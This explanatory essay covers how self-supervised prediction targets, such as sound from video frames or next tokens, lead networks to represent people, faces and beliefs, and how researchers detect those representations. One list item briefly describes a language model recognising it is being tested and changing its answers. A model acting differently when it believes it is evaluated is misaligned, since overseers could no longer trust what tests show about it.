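# Which prediction targets make models represent people and agents

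## Background: learning by prediction and how a detector for people is found

Self-supervised training teaches a neural network using correct answers taken from the data itself instead of human labels. Engineers hide part of each example and train the network to predict it from the rest. The hidden part, called the prediction target, may be the next word of a text, the next frames of a video or the sound that goes with a picture. Networks trained this way sometimes develop internal features that respond to people, faces or the beliefs of characters in a story, even though the training data had no labels for them.

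Owens, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Sight from Sound*, trained such a network on frames from ordinary videos. For each frame, they reduced 3.75 seconds of the accompanying sound to a list of 502 numbers describing properties such as the loudness of each frequency band and how much it varies. They then grouped these lists by similarity into 30 clusters. One cluster contained the sound of many people speaking at once, and another contained water and loud wind. The network received only the frame and had to predict the cluster of its sound. After each batch of frames, the training procedure compared the predictions with the true clusters and slightly adjusted the network's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, to reduce the error. No one labeled the images with words like "crowd" or "waterfall", but frames full of people tend to come with speech, so an internal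 feature that responds to people helps reduce the error.

A network of this kind passes the image through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes a number, called its activation, from the output of the previous layer. In a convolutional network, the usual type in this research, a unit applies the same small pattern of weights at every position in the image, so its output is a coarse map of where the image matches that pattern. A representation is a pattern of activations that encodes something about the input, and it may involve one unit or hundreds. A detector is a unit, or a direction (a weighted combination of units), that responds reliably to one kind of thing by some stated criterion. Studies use different criteria, so their counts of detectors are often not comparable.

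*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes the best-known early detectors for people. Le and colleagues trained a network with a billion connections to reconstruct still frames from 10 million YouTube videos, then tested its units on 37,000 photographs, 13,026 of them faces. The best unit told faces from other things with 81.7% accuracy. Answering "no face" every time would score 64.8%, and the best unit in the untrained network scored 67.0%. The best unit for human bodies reached about 77%. When they removed images with faces from the training data, face accuracy fell to 72.5%, so the detector depended on seeing faces in training. They chose the unit and its threshold on the test photographs, which inflates its accuracy somewhat, but the best of 100,000 simple filters, chosen the same way, reached only 74%.

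### Four levels

A face unit is a modest thing compared with an understanding of people, and it helps to keep four levels apart.

1. *Detecting a body or face.* A unit responds to the part of a photograph that a face occupies.
2. *Telling an agent from an object.* An agent is something whose behaviour is well predicted by its goals and beliefs. A network at this level would respond differently to a dot that goes round a wall to reach a target and a dot that bounces off the wall, though neither has a face.
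3. *Tracking what an agent wants or believes.* Maria puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and her brother moves them to a coat pocket. An observer who tracks only the facts expects her to look in the coat. An observer who tracks her false belief expects her to look in the drawer.
4. *A model's knowledge of its own situation.* A language model registers that the conversation it is processing is a test and not real use, and its answers change as a result.

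Evidence that a model represents one level doesn't show that it represents the next. A unit that detects faces may respond as strongly to a mannequin or a poster as to a real person. A network can separate agents from objects using a shortcut, such as whether something starts moving without a push, without representing goals. A model could follow the beliefs of every character in a story while having no information about itself.

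### Inspecting a unit's strongest responses

The most direct way to find out what a unit responds to is to look at the images that activate it most. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, did this for a network they had trained with human labels to name the type of scene in a photograph. They ran 200,000 images through the network and picked out those that activated each unit most. To find which part of an image mattered, they covered it with a small patch at about 5,000 different positions and recorded how much the activation changed. They then cut the top 60 images for each unit down to the regions that drove it and showed them to paid online workers. The workers named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and classed the theme as a colour, texture, object part, object and so on. The share of images that fit is the unit's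 precision. Zhou and colleagues analysed units with a precision above 75%, around 60% of the units in each layer.

Owens and colleagues adopted the procedure with a looser cut-off. They called a unit a detector for an object if at least 36 of its top 60 images (60%) contained the object. They accepted only objects as themes, not textures or colours.

Inspection needs no list of concepts made in advance, and its results are easy to check by eye. But the 60 images inspected are only 0.03% of the pool of 200,000, so a unit could pass as a person detector and still miss most people, or respond at half strength to other objects, such as coat racks. The results also depend on what the pool contains. If a large share of the images show people, a unit that responds to something only loosely connected with them, such as indoor lighting, will also have many people among its top 60. When Owens and colleagues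 replaced their video frames with photographs from two standard collections, they found fewer detectors overall, and detectors for babies in particular became rarer.

### Network dissection

Human inspection is also slow, and networks have grown. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the workers with Broden, a set of images in which people had already marked 1,197 concepts, most of them down to the pixel. The method treats each unit as if it outlined one of these concepts.

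1. Run every Broden image x through the network and record the activation map of unit k.
2. Find the threshold T that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and keep the region where the activation reaches T. This region is the unit's mask, M(x).
4. Compare the mask with L(x), the region that carries the label for concept c, by computing the intersection over union:

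   IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The bars denote pixel counts, and the sums run over the images that have at least one label of the same category as c. The unit counts as a detector for c if the score exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, only the one with the highest score counts.

Suppose a unit's masks cover 1,000 pixels in all, 4,000 pixels are labelled "person", and 300 pixels are in both groups. The union is 4,700 pixels, so the score is 300/4,700, or about 0.064. The unit counts as a person detector even though 70% of the area it picks out shows something else, so a "detector" in this sense need not respond mainly to people. The cut-off is low partly because the masks are small by design. If people filled 5% of the image area, a unit that responded only to people could score only about 0.1. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors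 but not the ranking of networks.

Network dissection scores every network on the same images by the same rule, so it can be used to compare prediction targets. Its labels are decent but imperfect. Human raters accepted 71% of the labels for the highest convolutional layer of a scene classifier as good descriptions, compared with 91% of labels written by people. They accepted 37% of the labels for the lowest layer.

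The method's vocabulary limits it more strictly. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* that a unit will not score well if it matches a concept missing from Broden. Broden's categories are scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. No pixel is labelled "has a goal" or "is mistaken about the keys", so for people the method can provide evidence only about bodies and faces.

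### Codes that no single unit carries

Inspection and network dissection both rely on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a single unit. Bau and colleagues tested this assumption by applying a random rotation to a layer of 256 units, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all of them. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so training had evidently aligned concepts with single units far more than chance would. The rotation destroys no information, since the next layer could undo it. A low count of detectors is therefore poor evidence that a network lacks a representation.

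Fong and Vedaldi (2018) found in *Net2Vec* that most concepts in the image networks they studied were encoded by several units, and that a single unit often helped to encode several concepts. A network could therefore represent people well without having any unit that qualifies as a person detector. Owens and colleagues acknowledge that this may be true of the networks they compared with their own.

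Researchers again disagree about how far single units can be trusted. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out the usual view in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that individual neurons often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for this, including a famous unit that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and blames weak tools and flaws in the design of one early image network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons in language models add to the output, not only at what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. In *LLMs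 are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open language models needs per token (a word or piece of a word) to keep its predictions almost intact. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. This work makes a detector more believable once someone has found it, but it doesn't make a failed search evidence that no detector exists.

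### Linear probes

A linear probe can pick up a representation that many units share. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced it as a tool for studying the layers of a network. Researchers freeze the trained network and feed it labelled examples, say 10,000 photographs of which half show people. For each photograph they record the activations of one layer as a list of numbers, h. They then train a simple classifier on these lists:

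ŷ = g(Wh + b)

The probe learns the weights W and b, and g turns the result into a probability. If the probe is accurate on new photographs, a weighted sum of the layer's activations is enough to tell whether a photograph contains people.

Whether an accuracy of 88% is good depends on the baseline. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies in which probes extract a good deal of information even from networks with random weights. A powerful probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) therefore train a second probe on the same inputs with random labels, which it can only memorise. They subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe and call the difference selectivity. Linear probes tend to be more selective than probes with extra layers, which is a good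 reason to keep the probe simple.

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it. Belinkov describes an experiment he ran with Ravichander and Hovy on networks whose training data never varied in some property. A probe could still learn to read the property from the networks' activity, even though the property could not help with the training task. An image network that preserves plenty of detail will also let a probe find people, whether or not anything later in the network depends on that information. A probe's failure is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot read.

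Probes work for any property that someone can label in examples, including what a character in a story believes. This makes them much more useful than network dissection at the higher levels, but also more likely to give misleading results. If the stories about false beliefs contain the word "secretly" more often than the other stories, a probe can score well just by detecting that word.

### Causal interventions

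Researchers test whether a network uses a representation by changing the representation and measuring the effect on the output. The simplest change is ablation, which sets a unit's activation to zero. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports the effect of ablating one unit in a network that classifies 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but some classes were affected more than others. A test of a person detector should therefore measure the outputs that ought to depend on people, as well as overall accuracy.

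*GAN Dissection* (2018) applies ablation to networks that generate images. Switching off 20 of 512 units tied to an object class removed some kinds of object from the generated scenes, but only made tables and chairs in conference rooms smaller and sparser. Switching off 20 units responsible for visual flaws brought a standard measure of distance from real images down from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units, the control that such experiments need, left it at 43.17. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) combines network dissection, which identifies the units that match a concept, with interventions that test what a classifier or an image generator does with them.

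If a representation spreads over many units, the intervention has to act on a direction. Let w be the direction that a probe has learned. Amnesic probing removes the part of the activity that lies along it,

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and checks whether the network's performance suffers. Steering instead adds a multiple of a direction to the activity. A third technique, activation patching, transplants activity from one input to another. Take a model that has read a version of the story in which Maria watches her brother move the keys. Researchers replace the activity along the supposed belief direction with the activity from the version in which she is out of the room. If the model now predicts that she will look in the drawer, something along that direction influences its prediction.

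Interventions give stronger evidence than probes, but they can produce both false negatives and false positives. Barez and colleagues note that an unchanged output does not prove that the network does not use the information, because a second copy elsewhere may have the same effect. A changed output may come from damage to other information encoded in the same direction, and an effect on one set of inputs may not carry over to another. A successful intervention also does not establish what the direction represents. If the phrase "left the room" appears whenever Maria is absent, a direction that encodes the phrase would pass the patching test as well as one that encodes her belief.

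## When does a prediction target require a representation of people?

Training on a prediction target rewards a network for representing people only as far as knowing about them improves the prediction. When training minimises log loss, as it does for language models and for networks that choose among sound clusters, this reward can be measured exactly. The loss on one example is −log₂ q, where q is the probability the network gave the correct answer. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of 3 bits.

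### The cost of ignoring people

Let p stand for the true probabilities of the target given the input, and q for the network's. The average loss has two parts:

average loss = H(target | input) + D(p ‖ q)

The conditional entropy, H(target | input), is the uncertainty that remains even for a predictor that has the input and the true probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p ‖ q), measures how far the network's probabilities q are from the true probabilities p. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are equal. Expected log loss therefore cannot fall below the conditional entropy, and a network reaches that minimum only by outputting the true probabilities. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, show that for language models this holds separately at every position in the text.

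Now suppose that a network's features leave out whether a person is present, and call everything else that it uses "the rest". The lowest loss it can reach is H(target | rest). A network that also represents presence can reach H(target | rest, person). The difference is

I(target; person | rest) = H(target | rest) − H(target | rest, person)

This quantity is the conditional mutual information. It is zero if a person's presence makes no difference to the target's probabilities once the rest is fixed. Otherwise it is positive and equals the network's average extra loss per example from ignoring people. Any other property can replace "person" in the formula, such as the skill of a chess player whose moves the network predicts.

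"The rest" must mean the network's other features, not the raw frame. The pixels already determine whether someone is in view, so a separate label for presence would add no information to the whole frame.

Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, give a reason to measure the benefit this way. They require that recoding the target not increase the benefit if the recoding keeps everything relevant. Only mutual information, up to a scale factor, meets this requirement for targets with three or more possible values, though other measures also meet it for yes-or-no targets. Squared error, by contrast, rewards only information that changes the average of the target. If a man in a doorway is equally likely to step left or right, his average position is the same as if he stood still, so predicting that he will move does not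 reduce a network's squared error.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a network sees a video frame and predicts whether the soundtrack contains speech. People appear in half of all frames. Speech occurs in 60% of the frames with people and in 10% of those without, so it occurs in 35% of frames overall. H(x) denotes the entropy of an event with probability x.

- Ignoring people, the best the network can do is output 0.35 every time. Its loss is H(0.35) = 0.934 bits.
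- Knowing whether people are present, it outputs 0.6 or 0.1. Its loss is ½ H(0.6) + ½ H(0.1) = ½ (0.971 + 0.469) = 0.720 bits.

The gain is 0.214 bits per frame. Most of the uncertainty about speech remains because people are often silent and voices often come from outside the picture.

The gain also depends on how often people appear. If they appeared in only 1% of frames, with the same chances of speech, the gain would drop to about 0.011 bits, a twentieth of the original figure. A person would matter as much as before in the frames that contain one, but this would barely affect the average loss.

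### Shortcuts

Now suppose that tables and chairs appear in every frame with people and in no other frame. A network that detects furniture can output 0.6 when it finds some and 0.1 when it doesn't, which already gives a loss of 0.720 bits. Adding a person detector doesn't lower the loss, because I(speech; person | furniture) = 0. Log loss therefore doesn't favor detecting people over using furniture as a shortcut.

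Real cues are less reliable. If furniture appears in 90% of the frames with people and 10% of those without, also detecting people saves a further 0.081 bits. But furniture alone provides more than 60% of the original gain, so the incentive to represent people is much weaker than the correlation between people and speech suggests.

In arguing for learning from sound, Owens and colleagues write that a network that predicts the sound of waves will be "forced" to detect water "or its close correlates, such as sand". They also list people among the things the network should ignore, because a few bathers don't change the sound of the sea. Predicting sound can therefore reward a network for detecting people in a café but for ignoring them on a beach. Training a comparison network on visual texture instead can show how much of a result is due to sound.

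### What "forced" can mean

Researchers often say that a prediction target forces a network to represent something. They may mean that the best possible predictor needs the information, that the network will tend to learn it in training, or that the trained network will store it in a form that a probe or a person can read. The log-loss argument establishes only the first of these claims, and only for information that the network's other features don't already provide.

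A trained network can lack information that the best predictor needs. Its capacity is limited, and a feature that improves prediction by 0.011 bits competes for that capacity with features that improve it far more. The weight updates that would build the feature are weak because the improvement is small. They may also depend on parts that don't exist yet. For example, half a face detector may not improve the prediction of speech at all.

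A network trained by latent prediction may not need to represent people. It predicts a learned encoding of missing or future video instead of the pixels, so training shapes the target as well as the prediction. *H-JEPA* (2026) contains a theorem about networks that predict the next encoding from the current one and an action. The lowest achievable error is zero exactly when the current encoding and the action determine the next encoding. An encoder that records only an unchanging background meets this condition and can leave out everything that moves. The theorem doesn't establish which zero-error encoding a network will learn, which depends on the biases of the training procedure.

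Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) give a more favourable result in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*. LeJEPA trains a network to give similar encodings to related views, such as neighbouring frames, while keeping the encodings spread out in a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. They consider worlds described by independent variables that drift gradually and have the same distribution in both views. If the variables are Gaussian, the best encoding is the true variables up to a rotation or reflection, so a linear probe can recover them. This is because distorting the variables reduces the agreement between views. If a variable has a correlation of 0.9 between frames, its quadratic component has a correlation of only 0.81 and its cubic component 0.73. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, within this class of worlds, no other distribution gives the guarantee. The guarantee therefore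 doesn't cover whether a person is present, which is a yes-or-no variable.

Even when a network has extracted the information, it may store it in a form that is hard to read. For example, two units might be both on or both off when someone is in view, with exactly one of them on when nobody is. Together they fully encode presence, but a linear probe fails because no weighted sum of the two separates the cases.

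Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study how far a model's outputs determine its representations. Earlier work had shown that, in a family of models that includes next-token predictors, two models with identical output probabilities have the same final representation up to an invertible linear map, provided that the representation uses all its dimensions. A linear probe that works on one model then has an equivalent on the other. Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly identical probabilities, as measured by KL divergence, do not guarantee this. Two models can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest loss and still have representations that no linear map relates. They found a similar mismatch between trained image classifiers of about equal accuracy, though in tests on synthetic data wider networks had more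 similar representations.

Stricter measures of how close two models' outputs are give better guarantees that their representations are similar. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) measures closeness using the logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends near-guarantees to earlier layers, and their strength depends on how evenly the later layers turn differences in activity into differences in output. Two models can agree in these ways without either having a readable code for people.

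*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows that two networks can produce the same output with different internal representations. It compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull, one evolved through an open-ended search and the other trained by gradient descent, the standard training method. The trained network had split single concepts into disconnected pieces and mixed them with unrelated ones, while the evolved network largely had not. Kumar and colleagues chose networks that draw a single image because every neuron in them can be displayed as a picture. They hypothesise that large models are similarly disorganised, but they have not shown this.

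### When what two views share is enough

Some conditions do guarantee a readable representation. Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, assume that the input and the target are independent once a label is known. In the worked example this means that once one knows whether people are present, nothing else in the frame helps to predict speech. If the network considers it probable to degree p that someone is present, its best output is

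s = 0.6p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.5p

and so p = 2s − 0.2. An output of 0.5 implies an 80% chance that someone is there. The same algebra works for many labels and for targets with many dimensions, as long as the average targets for the different labels are linearly independent. Lee and colleagues show that a linear classifier trained on the network's predictions can then match the best possible predictor of the label. The number of labelled examples it needs grows with the number of labels and not with the size of the image.

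Both conditions are hard to meet. A stadium and a library both contain people but sound quite different, so an output of 0.35 might mean "perhaps someone is there" or "certainly people, but in a library". Lee and colleagues address this by adding more hidden variables to the label, and they show that the error grows with the dependence that remains. The other condition fails when two labels have the same average target. A sleeping man and an empty bed make almost the same sound, so no amount of training on sound will separate them this way.

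Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020), in *Contrastive learning, multi-view redundancy, and linear models*, require something else. They study contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell true pairs, such as a frame and its own sound, from randomly matched ones. Linear functions of the learned features come close to the best prediction of a label if each view alone predicts it almost as well as both together. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the average squared differences between the prediction from each view alone and the prediction from both. With enough features the squared error is then at most about

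ε₁ + 2√(ε₁ε₂) + ε₂

In the worked example, the frame determines whether people are present, so ε₁ = 0. Speech is a poor guide to presence, so ε₂ = 0.18. This guarantees an error of at most 0.18, which is weak given that answering "50%" every time gives 0.25. But Lee and colleagues' argument shows that presence can be recovered exactly in the same example, so failing to meet one theorem's conditions doesn't show that the representation will be absent.

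Tsai, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Self-supervised Learning from a Multi-view Perspective*, express this point in bits for paired views, such as an image and its audio stream. If at most ε bits of the input's information about a task are missing from the target, a representation that captures everything the input shares with the target loses at most ε bits about the task. In the worked example, presence carries 1 bit, of which speech shares 0.214. That makes ε 0.786, so the theorem guarantees only 0.214 bits about presence, the same amount as the log-loss argument.

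Contrastive training may discard information that only one view carries. *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (2026) proves that if each view consists of a shared factor and a private one, and the private factors are independent of everything else, the mutual information between the views depends only on the shared factor. Under these conditions, contrastive training does not push the model to keep the private factors. The review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) gives the example of video paired with audio, where the shared information may be enough to recognise an object but not to track it.

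Some objectives go further and remove private information, meaning information found in only one view. *Asymmetric Multimodal Learning* (Shihata, 2026) analyses training that rewards agreement between two encodings and penalises whatever else they contain. If the encodings agree completely, they keep at most the information present in both views. On questions about computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, a model trained only for agreement scored 21%, and under 5% on counting. A version with a separate part for each view's private information scored 40%. Predicting sound from a picture does not by itself impose this penalty, so the network's features may still include information about a silent bystander, but the target does not reward keeping it.

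### Features that do not help with the next token

Language models present the opposite puzzle, since they often represent things that don't affect the next token. In the story where Maria's brother moves her keys while she is out, her false belief about where they are may not affect the word after "pocket", but it will matter when she comes back.

Riechers and colleagues note that two contexts can agree on the next token and differ later, so a model that carries forward only a summary must retain the facts that distinguish them. But a transformer, the usual type of language model, can access its activity at all earlier positions through a mechanism called attention, so it could in principle compute Maria's belief only when she returns.

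*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) traces where such features come from by splitting the training signal for a feature at a given position into three parts.

- *Direct learning* comes from the error on the very next token.
- *Pre-caching* comes from errors on later tokens, whose predictions draw on the activity at this position through attention.
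- *Circuit sharing* comes from errors whose path doesn't run through this activity at all. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful in one place also appears in places where it is useless.

Rofin and colleagues tested the account on a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network receives only lists of moves, and probes recover the contents of the board from its activity. At any moment, some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. Probes read these squares less well than the relevant ones, and the gap widened in deeper layers. The researchers then repeated the training run and measured how much each part of the training signal pushed the features towards their final form. For the irrelevant squares, the contribution of direct learning was indistinguishable from zero, while pre-caching and circuit sharing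 both contributed. The network therefore learns features for the irrelevant squares too, but less robustly.

Blocking parts of the signal confirms their role. In one artificial task, a solution needs the first layer to mark which tokens follow an "A" and the second layer to use those marks. Without pre-caching, the network never learned this solution, although the best predictor needs the information and the network could have represented it. In small models trained on children's stories, blocking pre-caching raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about as well as before, so simple syntax doesn't depend on pre-caching. Pre-caching did contribute to a feature that tracks how far into the story a token is. A character's belief is more like that feature than like a part of speech, but nobody has yet traced a belief this way.

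A model that pre-caches a feature is not necessarily planning. In Google's Gemma 2 model, the features that affected later predictions most, relative to their effect on the next one, contributed less than other features to predicting tokens several places ahead. Much apparent foresight may arise because the same features are useful for neighbouring tokens.

### Does prediction produce a world model?

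A world model represents the states and rules that generate the data, not just regularities in the data. The argument that prediction produces a world model starts from the best possible predictor. Riechers and colleagues group together all contexts that imply the same probabilities for every possible continuation. These groups are called predictive states, and the least a model must remember to predict as well as possible is which one the current context belongs to. If a hidden process generates the data, the best predictor behaves as if it kept track of the probabilities of the hidden states. For stories, the hidden states would include what the characters want and believe. But predictive states contain only distinctions that show up in the data, so two beliefs that always lead to the same words and actions belong to the same state.

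*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent comes close enough to the best performance on a wide enough range of goals, its choices contain a model of its environment. The proof covers only environments that the agent can observe fully, and it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. These results support the view that general competence requires a world model, but they don't apply to a network that has only learned to predict sound from a photograph.

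The main objection is that a network can predict well without learning the model one hoped for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could predict the paths of planets in solar systems it had never seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the gravitational force on a planet. This should be easy for a network that has learned Newton's mechanics, because the force follows from the masses and positions. The transformer predicted the forces poorly, and the law of gravity that best described its predictions was nonsensical and changed with the sample of solar systems. In Othello, they found that models generalised by the set of legal next moves more than by the board itself. Rofin and colleagues attribute this bias to direct learning.

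Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Kepler to Newton* that the set-up caused the failure. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together, and did so badly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training contexts to stop errors from building up. With a long context, the network fitted an ellipse to the whole path, as Kepler did. When they restricted its attention to the immediate past, it learned to represent Newton's forces. The network predicted the next position in both cases, so the target alone did not determine which model it learned.

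A network may predict a pedestrian's path by extending the curve of her last few steps or by representing where she is going. On an open pavement both methods may be equally accurate, so training on such scenes does little to make the network represent her goal. If a barrier blocks her way, extending the curve predicts that she will walk into it, while a network that represents her goal can predict that she will go around it.

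## Predicting sound from a still image

A single frame shows no movement, so a network that predicts sound from it must rely on what things look like. In *Ambient Sound Provides Supervision for Visual Learning*, Owens, Wu and colleagues (2016) asked whether a network trained this way would develop object detectors without object labels. They extended the study in *Learning Sight from Sound* (2017).

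### The target

The obvious target would be the sound at the instant of the frame. But a picture of a crowd suggests speech without showing which syllable anyone is uttering. Owens and colleagues therefore based their 3.75-second summary on statistics that ignore exact timing. They split the sound into 32 frequency bands, roughly as the inner ear does, and traced how the loudness of each band rises and falls. The 502 numbers in the summary are:

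- the average loudness of each band and how much it varies (64 numbers);
- the strength of fluctuations at ten speeds, from 0.5 to 200 per second, in each band (320);
- the correlations between bands one, two, three or five steps apart (117);
- the overall loudness (1).

Surf and wind resemble white noise, so their bands are less correlated than those of speech.

After sorting the summaries into the 30 clusters, the researchers dropped the half of the examples farthest from the centre of their cluster. The network trained on 1.8 million frames from 360,000 Flickr videos, many of them home recordings. On new videos, it picked the right cluster 15.8% of the time. Random guessing would score 3.3%, and always choosing the most common cluster would score 6.6%. The network predicts sound poorly, which is unsurprising because so many sounds come from outside the picture.

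### What the units detected

Of the 256 units in the sound network's top convolutional layer, 91 met the criterion for object detectors, which was 36 matching images out of 60. One of the researchers judged that 49 of these 91 detected things with a characteristic sound. A large share of the detectors were for adults, babies and crowds. A network of similar design, trained on human labels to name types of scene, had more detectors (117), but only 26 were for things with characteristic sounds. Networks trained to track objects or estimate camera motion had fewer detectors than the sound network, mostly for things like grass and water.

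Deciding what has a characteristic sound was somewhat subjective. Fireworks, for instance, didn't count because the clips that showed them mostly contained wind or speech. But this subjectivity is unlikely to explain the gap between 54% of detectors in one network and 22% in the other.

Owens and colleagues also listened to the 30 clips that activated each detector most, and heard the object's own sound in only 43.7% of them. Much of the shortfall comes from detectors for things with no characteristic sound. Among the other 49 of the 91 detectors the share was 81.2%, which gives 43.7% overall if the rest count as zero. The scene network was trained without sound, yet the corresponding share for its 26 detectors was 75.9%. The sound network's units therefore seem to respond to things that often make noise, such as people, with little sign that they distinguish when those things are making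 noise from when they are silent.

### Why people emerge

Several of the 30 clusters contain speech. One is the cluster with many people speaking at once, and another consists mainly of quiet indoor scenes with children talking. To see which parts of a picture the network linked with each cluster, Owens and colleagues trained a version that makes a separate prediction at each position in the image and averages the predictions. The predictions for speech clusters often came from faces, and those for flowing water from waterfalls.

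They then tested how well objects in a photograph can be recognised from the predicted sound alone. They trained linear classifiers to recognise 20 kinds of object in a standard collection of photographs, using only the network's 30 cluster probabilities for each photograph. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is 100% if every photograph that contains the object ranks above every photograph that doesn't. The score for people was 75%. The next best was 28%, for cars, and the average over all 20 categories was 14.7%.

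The 75% should be compared with a baseline, because average precision tends to be higher for common categories, and every network in the comparison scored best on people. A network whose weights were set by a simple clustering method, with no prediction task, reached 70% on people. But its classifier used thousands of activations, while the sound classifier used 30 numbers that were almost useless for recognizing most other objects. Predicting a sound cluster evidently depends a good deal on whether there are people in the frame.

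The sound network's top convolutional layer scored 85% for people. A version trained to predict only the frequency spectrum during a thirtieth of a second scored 81%, so the longer summary helped a little. Networks trained on human labels for objects or scenes scored 90% or 91%.

### Replacing sound with texture

A network trained on so many home videos might develop person detectors whatever its target. To check what sound contributes, Owens and colleagues kept the clustering method but replaced the 502 sound numbers with 512 numbers describing the frame's visual texture by how often small patterns, called textons, occur in it. The resulting clusters still looked coherent, and the pictures in each had objects in common.

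The network trained on these clusters rarely developed object detectors. Its units mostly responded to "stuff" such as grass and water. Linear classifiers trained on its top convolutional layer also did worse:

| Classifier's task | Trained on sound | Trained on texture |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kinds of object (mean average precision) | 45.8% | 37.5% |
| People only (average precision) | 85% | 74% |
| 397 kinds of scene (accuracy) | 22.9% | 15.2% |

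Owens and colleagues think the texture network learned to approximate the texture features, which it could do without recognising anything. Unlike those features, sound stays much the same when the light changes or the camera moves. Two photographs of a café, one dark and one bright, may have few pixels in common even when the same murmur of voices accompanies both. To predict that sound from either photograph, the network has to find something the two share, and people are a good candidate.

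The control shows that clustering and a stream of home videos are not enough to produce many object detectors. It doesn't show that the target has to be sound, because the texture target differs from sound in two ways. It comes from the picture, and it is easy to compute from pixels. Another target that is hard to compute from pixels and unaffected by lighting might work as well as sound. The control also shows that a network can represent people without having many object detectors, since the texture network had hardly any, but a classifier using its representation still found people with 74% average precision.

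Bau and colleagues used network dissection to examine the sound network. They too found some object and part detectors, and suggested that recognising people and cars helps to predict sound. But texture detectors dominated the self-supervised networks they tested. The two groups' results differ partly because Owens and colleagues did not accept textures as labels. Bau and colleagues also found detectors for people's heads in networks trained to solve picture puzzles or to colour photographs, so a network can develop them without being trained on sound.

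It also matters how finely the target divides sounds. Using only two clusters made the features much less useful for recognising objects, and using more than 30 helped slightly. Owens and colleagues also trained networks on AudioSet, a collection of videos that people have labelled with 527 kinds of sound. Predicting the human labels gave a mean average precision of 55.6% on the 20 objects, compared with 47.5% for predicting 30 clusters on the same videos. The clusters evidently blur distinctions worth learning. But the annotators watched the videos as they listened, so some of the gain may come from what they saw.

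### Matching a frame with a sound

*Look, Listen and Learn* (Arandjelović and Zisserman, 2017) trains a network to predict whether a video frame and one second of sound belong together. True pairs come from the same moment of one video, and false pairs combine a frame from one video with sound from another. One part of the network turns the frame into 512 numbers, and a second part does the same for the sound's spectrogram, an image of its frequencies over time. A few more layers compare the two lists. Both parts start from random weights, so the network learns which properties of a sound matter instead of relying on a hand-made summary.

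If half of the pairs are true, the best possible network judges a pair by how much more often the frame and the sound occur together than they would by chance:

odds that the pair is true = P(frame, sound) / (P(frame) × P(sound))

In the earlier example, half of all frames contain people, and speech occurs in 60% of those frames, 10% of the others and 35% overall. If a frame with people is matched with a clip of speech, the odds that they are a true pair are 0.6/0.35, or about 1.7 to 1. For an empty frame, the odds are 0.1/0.35, or about 0.3 to 1. A network that could detect only people and speech would correctly classify 75% of true pairs and 50% of false ones, or 62.5% overall. The matching task therefore rewards detecting people, as predicting the sound does, because their presence changes which sounds are likely.

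The network was right 78% of the time on Flickr videos, where chance is 50%. On a smaller collection of videos showing 34 human actions, it scored 74%. A network whose visual and auditory features were trained on human labels for those actions also scored 74%. Informal tests suggested that people do only a few percent better, since one frame and one second of sound give them little information.

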